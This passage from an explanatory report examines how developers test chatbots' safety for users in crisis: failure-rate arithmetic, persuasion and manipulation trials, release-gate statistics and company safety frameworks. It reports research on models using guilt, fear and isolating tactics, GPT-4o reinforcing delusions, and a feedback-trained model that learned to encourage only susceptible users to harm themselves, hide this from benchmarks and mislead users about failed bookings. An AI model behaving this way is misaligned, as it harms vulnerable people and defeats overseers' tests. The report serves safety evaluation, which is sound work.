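OpenAI picked the conversations in its self-harm test for their difficulty, so the 9% of replies that fell short can't be used as the failure rate for the same 1.8 million people. Multiplying the two would wrongly give 162,000 people. Suppose that 5% of at-risk users have conversations as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails 9% of them and 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.64%, or about 11,500 people. This result depends heavily on the 5%, which can't be estimated from a test set of only hard conversations.

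A reply can fall short of OpenAI's standard without being dangerous. Some of the 9% may have been kind replies that left out a crisis line. Multiplying the 9% by the number of people at risk would count these minor faults together with replies that could contribute to a death.

The calculation can also come out too low. The 1% in the first example is a share of people, but most tests measure failures per reply or per conversation. If each person has five conversations a week, each with an independent 1% risk of an unsafe answer, about 4.9% of them will receive at least one that week, or roughly 88,000 people instead of 18,000. The 0.15% figure also includes only users who show explicit signs, which leaves out those who hide how they feel.

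To make a defensible estimate of a model's failure rate, a developer needs a random sample of real conversations with people at risk, including the ordinary ones that no tester would choose. The developer can use the sample to measure how common the hard cases are and how the model handles the rest. The developer can make a first estimate from past conversations before release and check it against live use afterwards.

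## Testing whether a model can persuade or manipulate

Researchers are not allowed to test whether a model can talk real people into self-harm, so they measure something safer and infer the danger from it. Each of the four usual substitutes depends on a different assumption.

| Substitute | What testers measure | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless persuasion of consenting adults | How far a conversation shifts an opinion or a small payment | A person in crisis responds to influence much as a calm volunteer does |
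| Games between models | How often one model gets another to pay or to say something | A model gives in to the same pressure as a person |
| Simulated vulnerable users | How the tested model treats someone who seems easy to influence | The imitation draws out the same replies as a real person would |
| Scoring tactics in transcripts | How often the model uses guilt, fear and similar tactics | Graders can recognise the tactics, and the tactics do harm |

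A trial that records only whether people changed their minds cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A model may change someone's view of a tax by giving them accurate facts or by inventing false ones.

### Trials on opinions and donations

The most demanding trial tested AI against people who persuade for a living or in competitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Oxford University, first posted the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

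In the first three experiments, adults recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the researchers could subtract any change in ratings not caused by persuasion.

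The researchers gave the human side many advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
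| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI within the second experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

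The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

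The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

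Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also offered the donors a new bonus about four and a half months after the conversation and found no lasting difference. Fading is reassuring when the subject is a tax proposal, but much less so in a suicidal crisis, because a change of mind that lasts one night could be enough to lead to a death.

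### Attempts at manipulation and success

Google DeepMind measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often people change their minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers divided them into three groups:

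- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal, which the researchers had told not to deceive anyone or make up facts.
- The rest read cards with one-sided arguments and did not use AI.

Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and they told participants this at the end with a video and a compulsory quiz.

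The researchers report results as odds ratios. In the investment task, 65% of people switched sides when the manipulative model opposed their first choice, compared with 35% of those who read cards opposing theirs. The odds of switching were about 65 to 35 with the model and 35 to 65 with the cards, which gives a ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

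| Odds of switching sides, compared with the cards | Investment | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to manipulate | 3.44 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Model given only a hidden goal | 3.05 | 1.83 | 0.79 |

In the policy conversations, an automated grader looked for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises, false urgency, and appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal. Yet the model told to manipulate did not change significantly more minds. A developer would need to measure both tactics and changed minds, because tactic counts alone would greatly overestimate the difference in effect, while changed minds alone would not show the difference in conduct.

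Both measurements are useful for protecting vulnerable users. A model that tells a teenager their parents are lying has done something wrong even if the teenager ignores it. Testers can also count attempts before release without exposing anyone to harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities only when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. No ethical experiment can produce that harm, so evidence gathered before release has to come largely from counting attempts.

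The researchers had given the model a hidden goal, so the 8.8% does not measure its ordinary propensity to manipulate. The closest figure to ordinary use comes from simulated conversations in which they only asked the model to help someone decide. The grader found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of those replies. This may still be too high for real users, because in the other two conditions the simulated conversations produced more than twice as many tactics as the real ones.

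People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had blamed some other group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But casting doubt on the people around a user deserves special attention from testers, because it can isolate someone who needs help. The invented reply to the student in an earlier example, "They'll think less of you if you tell them", casts this kind of doubt.

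The grader was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a set chosen to include borderline ones. On a small sample of those, agreement between the experts and the grader was only 0.15, apparently measured as kappa. Experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance. The counts of tactics are therefore rough. The researchers had also checked the grader only on conversations about public policy.

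The weak results for health are also hard to interpret. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, perhaps because its safety training made it stick to the information it had been given. The cards were also unusually persuasive, since they took the form of personal reviews from other users, and this made the model look weaker by comparison. Choosing a sleeping tablet in an experiment has little in common with a mental health crisis, and the researchers name mental health, companionship and vulnerable people as subjects for future work.

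### Games between models and GPT-4o's rating

OpenAI used to test persuasion partly by having models play games against each other. In one, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which in the game had just received $100. In the other, a model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without revealing what it was trying to do.

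GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its conversations, more often than any other model tested. It did so by asking for as little as two or three dollars, and another OpenAI system, deep research, collected more money overall. Which model was the better manipulator therefore depends on whether success is measured by how often a model was paid or by how much it collected. In the word game, GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time.

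Developers can repeat such games thousands of times at little cost and without deceiving anyone. The games can reveal a new tactic or a sudden jump in skill between versions. But GPT-4o is a poor substitute for a frightened person, because it has no savings to lose and no history with the con artist, and a trick that works on it may depend on a quirk of its training. A single short game also lacks the "repeated exposure or emotional reliance" that OpenAI, in the same document, said was often part of the real-world influence operations it had detected. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach for that reason.

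OpenAI had also run trials with people. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model's persuasion risk as medium for text and low for voice, using thresholds the company had set in advance. A high rating would have delayed release until safeguards reduced the risk. For text, OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI judged that it had barely crossed the threshold for medium risk.

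To test voice persuasion, the company surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a real result. Conversations with the AI shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and AI audio clips shifted them 78% as much as human clips. Both AI effects had almost disappeared a week later.

The medium rating therefore described political persuasion and did not measure whether GPT-4o would agree with a delusion or become someone's only confidant. During testing, OpenAI noticed that some people spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, including one who said "This is our last day together". OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless and that it intended to study emotional reliance further.

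Google DeepMind has gone further with human trials. It used the method described by Akbulut and colleagues to produce the harmful manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, its equivalent of a system card. The first published results did not include how often the model attempted manipulation, but the longer paper added this.

Testers can examine more dangerous tactics if no real person receives the messages. *CogManip* (2026) tests covert manipulation over several turns, including emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses, so it uses a language model as the user. The results cannot show whether the tactics would have worked on a real person.

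### How a model can learn to single out susceptible users

A developer can make a model manipulative by accident. Companies can train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. If some users reward harmful encouragement, the model can learn to give it to them while behaving well with everyone else.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to many simulated users, who approved or disapproved. The researchers then trained the model with KTO, a method that uses single replies marked good or bad, to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely. They repeated this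 until approval stopped rising.

In the therapy conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence. When every user rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to do so within a few rounds.

The researchers then changed the mix of simulated users so that most were independent and disapproved of harmful encouragement, while the rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and rewarded such encouragement. Each conversation began with a short description of the user that hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give the others suitable advice. It did this even when the description didn't explicitly call the susceptible users gullible.

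A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are independent and 20 are susceptible. Independent users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. For susceptible users, the rates are 20% and 90%.

| What the model does | Approvals from 980 independent users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
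| Gives everyone good advice | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Selective behaviour scores highest, so training that rewards approval pushes the model towards it. The total score rises only from 788 to 802, so a manager watching user satisfaction would see a small improvement, while the model was now encouraging all 20 susceptible users to harm themselves or others.

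Ordinary tests can miss this. If 2% of test users are susceptible and the tester runs 50 conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of them involve a susceptible user (0.98^50). Williams and colleagues also used public tests to check their models for sycophancy and toxic language. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model, probably because the test messages lacked the cues that triggered its bad behaviour.

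To prevent the problem, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In a separate task where the chatbot booked travel for users, this filter stopped it from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

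When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a model trained in this way almost always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so testers should judge the reply itself, even when the explanation sounds caring.

The experiment shows that selective harm can arise from a simple reward, but not that any released chatbot behaves this way. The researchers chose which users would reward encouragement, used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. They saw a similar rise in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm did not increase much.

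The evidence from real people comes from lower-stakes situations. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggests that released products can also become too agreeable, but it gives no evidence that the model targeted particular users.

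Developers can test whether a model targets susceptible users by changing only the description of the user. For example, they could send the same 200 messages twice, once from someone who makes their own decisions and once from someone who says they do whatever the chatbot suggests. If the model gives 3 unsafe replies to the first user and 19 to the second, the overall unsafe rate is 5.5%, but the second user received more than six times as many unsafe replies. The descriptions should resemble those used in the model's training, including anything in its memory of past chats, because unfamiliar descriptions might not trigger the behaviour.

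### Whether persuasiveness predicts danger to vulnerable users

Persuasion trials are most useful for protecting vulnerable people if models that are better at changing minds are also more dangerous to someone in crisis. But the danger might come mainly from a chatbot agreeing with a despairing person and being available all night. A developer who believes this would spend more on testing for sycophancy and emotional reliance.

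General persuasiveness is worth worrying about. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy proposals and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims, and someone exhausted and frightened would probably do no better.

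The skill also matters when someone else controls the model. An abuser could use it to write to a victim, as Microsoft's grooming role-play had already shown. A company could also give a chatbot a hidden goal, such as keeping people in the app. Google DeepMind's results show that such a goal is enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even when the instructions don't mention manipulation.

However, the people in these trials differ from a person in crisis. They were adults who had chosen to take part, talked to a stranger for a few minutes, and had at most a little money at stake. The AI usually had to move them away from their existing view, which it did by making many factual claims. A person who already believes that nobody would miss them may get worse if a chatbot simply agrees, which it can do every night.

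Even for harmless persuasion, results for one kind do not predict results for another well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. In Google DeepMind's tests, results in one subject did not reliably predict results in another, and results for Indian participants nearly always differed from those for British and American participants. Generalising from persuasion about investments to persuasion about suicide is a much larger step than any of these.

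GPT-4o's test results also support the second view. In OpenAI's trials, the model was no more persuasive than human writers overall, but Transluce later found that it reinforced simulated users' delusions or mania in more than two-thirds of conversations. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times after rating it, and one model is not enough to establish a pattern.

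The chance of harm depends on both how often a model does something dangerous and how strongly it influences people. As an invented example, suppose one model tries to talk a user into harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with people at risk, and succeeds 10% of the time. Another never argues for harm but agrees with the user's despair in 1 of every 200 such conversations, and this leads to harm 1% of the time. The first model would cause harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the second in 1 of every 20,000, so the second would cause harm five times as often, even though each of its dangerous responses is a tenth as likely to lead to harm.

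For ordinary chatbot use, the second view fits the evidence better, so a low persuasion score should not reassure anyone about vulnerable users. A high score is still a reason for caution, particularly if other people can give the model its instructions. None of these studies measured both persuasion and behavior toward vulnerable users in the same models, which would be the most direct way to settle the question. Researchers could rank a dozen or more models by how much they shift volunteers' opinions, and then by how often they encourage or isolate simulated users in distress. If the rankings matched closely, a persuasion trial could serve as an early warning. Otherwise, developers would do better to spend the money on long conversations with simulated users and on clinicians to read them.

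## Turning test results into a release decision

A launch gate is a test result that a model must meet before its developer may release it. A company without one has to decide how serious a fault is after finding it, often just before a planned launch, when delay costs most. Suppose a company wants to replace its current chatbot model with a new candidate and gives both 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The current model breaks the safety standard in 40 conversations and the candidate in 55. The company could reach its decision in five steps:

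1. Set the threshold before anyone sees the results.
2. Compare the candidate with the current model.
3. Decide who may overrule a failed test, and on what conditions.
4. Choose a response if the candidate fails.
5. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

### Setting the threshold

A manager who has seen a failure rate of 5.5% can easily find reasons why 6% is an acceptable limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds in advance for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that suggest a model may have dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds", which give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.

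Besides the percentage required for release, the company should write down which conversations it will use, how many, which grader will score them and what counts as a failure. Otherwise, a team whose model failed could switch to a more lenient grader without changing the required percentage. The company should also limit retests, because a candidate with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8^5).

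Serious failures need their own threshold. Suppose the current model failed 40 times, leaving out a source of help in 36 cases and encouraging self-harm or giving practical help with it in the other 4. The candidate's 55 failures might divide into 38 and 17. Dangerous failures would then have more than quadrupled, although total failures rose only from 40 to 55. The company has to choose these categories before the test. If it checks ten categories afterwards, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will look significantly worse by luck, assuming the models are equally safe and the categories are independent.

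Whether a candidate looks like an improvement also depends on which model it is compared with. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on its mental health tests than the October 2025 version of GPT-5, but better than the August version. A company can hide a decline by choosing the older model for comparison. It should normally use the model that people would keep using if it cancelled the launch.

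If a company only compares each new model with the previous one, safety can decline slowly. A rule that allows each model's failure rate to be 1 percentage point higher than the last would allow a rise from 4% to 9% over five releases. A fixed ceiling on the failure rate prevents this, provided the company keeps using the same test conversations and scoring standard.

### How the burden of proof decides the outcome

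In the example, the candidate failed 1.5 percentage points more often than the current model. To see how much of this could be chance, the company calculates a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is each model's failure rate and *n* is the number of conversations per model:

difference ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The interval runs from about −0.4 to 3.4 points. The candidate could be slightly safer than the current model or fail nearly twice as often, and two reasonable release rules lead to opposite decisions.

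| Rule | What the interval must show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Block only proven harm | To block, all of it must lie above 0 | Release, because it extends down to −0.4 |
| Demand proof that the candidate is at most 1 point worse | To release, all of it must lie below 1 | Block, because it extends up to 3.4 |

If the candidate's true failure rate is 5.5% and the other model's is 4%, a test of this size has only about a 35% chance of showing that the candidate is worse, so the first rule would release it about two times in three. The second rule often blocks safe models. If both models have a true failure rate of 4%, the candidate has only about a 21% chance of passing.

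A larger test reduces both problems. With 10,000 conversations per model and the same failure rates, the interval would run from 0.9 to 2.1 points, and both rules would block the candidate. The company would need about 6,000 conversations per model to give an equally safe candidate an 80% chance of passing the second rule.

The first rule gives developers a reason to test less. With 200 conversations per model, a candidate could fail 17 times while the current model fails 8 times and still pass, because the interval for the difference in failure rates would just include zero. Under the second rule, a developer with a safe model has a reason to run a larger test. This is a strong argument for the second rule when the company that wants to launch the model also decides how much to test it.

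Running both models on the same conversations can also change the decision. Suppose both models failed the same 30 conversations, only the current model failed another 10, and only the candidate failed another 25. The totals are still 40 and 55, but the comparison now depends on the 35 conversations where the results differed. The interval narrows to between 0.3 and 2.7 points, so the first rule would block the candidate too.

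A company could combine the rules by releasing a candidate that it has shown to be within the margin, blocking one that it has shown to be worse, and testing further when it has shown neither. It also has to decide what to do if the results are still inconclusive on the launch date, and that default determines the outcome of most close cases.

When the risk is a major cyberattack, OpenAI places the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the highest risk level, and it acted on that possibility without waiting for proof. A company could apply the same standard to answers that encourage self-harm, but it would have to allow some margin because no finite test can rule out every failure.

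### Who may overrule a failed test

A rule that blocks the release of any model that fails a test needs to allow exceptions. A faulty grader could fail a safe model, or the model already in use could have a fault so dangerous that even a flawed replacement would be better.

For the risks in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the leadership can reject it or decide without the group. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions.

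This makes one person clearly responsible, but that person also answers for revenue and launch dates, and the board can prevent harm only if it hears of the problem in time. For an exception to a self-harm gate, a company could require a second signature from a senior clinician who does not report to the product team. The exception should expire after a few weeks, so that the company has to fix the fault or justify the release again. A second signature could slow an urgent repair, so staff should be able to restore an earlier, tested model without one.

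Testers may notice problems that no test measures. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o "felt slightly off" in April 2025, and that OpenAI released it anyway because trial users liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. A rule letting any two testers delay a launch for a short review would give such concerns some influence over the decision. Testers would sometimes raise false alarms, but a two-day delay is worth accepting to find a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

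The written record should include the threshold and the reason for it, the number of failures of each kind, the decision, any dissent and the conditions for release. Part of an invented entry might read: "We set a limit of 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations and found 17. The clinical lead read all 17 and found that 12 came from conversations that began with an indirect hint of distress. We have postponed the launch and will retrain the model, then retest it on 3,000 new conversations." With the full record, an outsider could check whether the company did as it promised, and next year's team would know why the limit was 5.

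OpenAI requires documentation of this kind for the risks in its framework. It keeps a record of the advisory group's reasoning, lets employees request a summary, and promises to publish its reasons for major releases. The framework does not cover self-harm, so these commitments don't apply to self-harm results.

### Responses short of cancelling

A company whose candidate fails can often change the model or the product and still launch. Each change leaves part of the problem unsolved.

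| Response | What it can reduce | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The failures that testers found | The same fault in unfamiliar wording, and any new over-refusal |
| Routing sensitive chats to another model | Failures in chats that the router recognises | Chats with only indirect signs of distress |
| Age limits or a teen version | Some harm to minors | Harm to vulnerable adults and to minors whom the product takes for adults |
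| Removing a feature | Harm that depends on the feature, such as a voice that encourages attachment | Faults in the model itself |
| Staged release | The number of people exposed at first | Harm to the first users, and failures too rare to notice among them |

More training is the only one of these options that can remove the fault from the model. After training, the team should retest the model on conversations that weren't used in training. It should also repeat the other safety tests, because a model that learns to be more careful about suicide may start refusing to help worried parents, or become so gentle that it stops contradicting delusions.

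Routing is quicker, and OpenAI already uses it. In the example, the company could launch the candidate but route conversations about self-harm to the current model. If the router caught a random 80% of these conversations, the failure rate would be 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 5.5% = 4.3%, close to the current model's 4%. But a router misses indirect hints more often than open statements. If the candidate's extra failures all occurred after such hints, the rate could stay close to 5.5%. The company should therefore test the router and both models together on the conversations that the candidate failed.

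Removing a feature can hurt people who have come to depend on it, as the distress of Replika's users showed. A company can avoid this by testing a feature before anyone uses it. If it has to withdraw one later, it should give notice and tell people where else they can find support.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not make a model's release depend on its failure rate in self-harm conversations, and Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind has a formal threshold for manipulation, but it applies only to harm on a far larger scale than harm to one user.

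OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

A chatbot that deepened many users' despair would probably count as a plausible and measurable risk. But it might well fail the other criteria, because people could already find encouragement to self-harm online, and the harm would accumulate one person at a time, giving the company a chance to correct the model along the way. The definition makes sense for sudden catastrophes, but it leaves out a product that contributes to a few deaths a month, even if the company is certain this is happening.

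The testing methods do not fit self-harm well either. OpenAI tests the tracked capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find the most that a determined attacker could extract, but a self-harm test has to examine how the model replies with its safety training in place. OpenAI's framework also covers only releases with a plausible chance of reaching a new danger level. An update that made a chatbot warmer and more flattering could be risky for a lonely user and still fall outside it.

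Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model rated above "medium" risk. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's written persuasion a medium rating in 2024. It then removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI now relies on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), a ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study its models' effects on emotional well-being.

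According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI would no longer test for these harms before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, partly defended the removal of a different commitment, on testing modified versions of models. He said it was better to remove a promise than to keep it and not follow it, but that OpenAI should be clearer about having backed off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He pointed out that its old "critical" level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argued that society may need to respond to such a model, but that its developer would still be responsible for it.

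When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, vulnerable users probably lost little direct protection, because its persuasion trials had measured political opinions. But persuasion was the only tracked category in which a finding about a model's influence on people could formally have stopped a launch. Mowshowitz's objection to the change is strong for a model that could persuade almost anyone of anything, because an abuser could use it against someone in crisis.

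OpenAI's October 2025 promise to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests was a partial replacement. The company kept the promise at least for GPT-5.1, reporting on both subjects, but it released GPT-5.1 Instant despite the slight decline on mental health. A standard test can block a release only if some result would stop the launch, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide on releases.

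*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again revising the framework, after Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. The safety announcements that OpenAI listed from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include a revised Model Spec but no new version of the framework. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that, under the revised Model Spec, models should minimise harm and help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect it. The Model Spec is a target for training, so a model can fall short of it and still launch.

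Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) as voluntary and aimed at catastrophic risks. A harmful answer to one person in crisis would not be a risk of that kind. The company publishes its results on suicide and self-harm separately, in its system cards.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also warned that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The same trade-off applies to a release limit on self-harm risk. A strict limit doesn't protect users if executives waive it at every launch, and neither does a limit loose enough for every model to pass.

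Google DeepMind comes closest to making release conditional on manipulation risk. Its threshold describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. If a model reached this level, the company would have to assess the remaining risk, write a safety case (a structured argument that the release is safe enough) and obtain internal approval before releasing the model to the public. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially, but version 3.1 of its safety framework, published on 17 April 2026, still included it.

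Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation concerns people who misuse a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that agrees with a despairing user would not reach it, because nobody is misusing the chatbot and it may not be very persuasive. The April version of the framework introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set these levels for biological and other weapons and for models that might evade human control, and said it might add others. A tracked level for manipulation would bring the framework closer to covering the risks vulnerable users face.

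When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable if a new release would add little danger, but if every company reasoned this way, one careless competitor could lower the standard for all. The approval process is also hard to judge from outside. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the lower levels but criticised the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

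Google uses launch thresholds for child safety. According to ConductAtlas, the company stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro had met the "required launch thresholds" that its expert teams had developed. The statement gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the thresholds are or how much they concern self-harm. But it shows that a large developer can make release depend on a safety result for a particular vulnerable group.

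### What the law requires

Few legal duties concern the test itself. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies regardless of what the developer's tests found. The weaknesses it lists do not include being in a suicidal crisis, although a person in crisis may also be young or disabled.

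The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that, before releasing a model, they will assess the risk of harmful manipulation and decide whether it is acceptable by criteria they set themselves. The code mainly covers influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers. As with Google DeepMind's threshold, a company could satisfy it without testing how its chatbot responds to individual vulnerable users, such as an isolated teenager.

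California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. An operator may offer one only if it has a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish the procedure, and people injured by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025. Neither law, as enacted, sets a maximum failure rate or prescribes a test before release. An operator could therefore have a well-written procedure and a chatbot that often fails to follow it, although the operator's own test results might then be used against it in court.

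A second California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. GovAI notes that such regulation builds on companies' voluntary frameworks, so the laws have tended to keep the frameworks' focus on mass harm.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they did not set a standard for test results to meet.

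### Whether a bad result should stop a release

Supporters of gradual release argue that developers learn most from real use. Test conversations are artificial, simulated users differ from people, and no team can think of every situation. OpenAI says measurements from live use can detect changes in how people behave, which its prepared tests cannot. If a company starts with a small group and watches closely, it can find faults while few people are exposed. Waiting can also harm people in crisis, who continue to use the older model, which may be worse.

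A developer learns little about rare failures from a small release. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 5.5% one, it needs about 3,150 relevant conversations per model. If 0.15% of users have one such conversation each week, the developer would have to give the candidate to about 2.1 million people for a week and compare them with as many who keep the current model. The first users also haven't agreed to test whether a chatbot is safe in a crisis, and their approval is a poor guide to whether something is wrong, as the GPT-4o update showed. Gradual release works best after a candidate has passed its tests, to find problems the tests missed.

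Others would block any model that does worse on self-harm. A death is irreversible, while a company can recover from a late launch. A firm limit also protects staff who want to delay, since they can point to a rule instead of having to win an argument against the whole sales plan. Companies already accept the principle of firm limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A strict block on release can backfire when the candidate model is better in other ways. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 conversations with people at risk concern suicidal thoughts and 3,000 concern psychosis or mania.

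| Model used | Failures on suicidal thoughts | Failures on psychosis or mania | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 280 (4%) | 600 (20%) | 880 |
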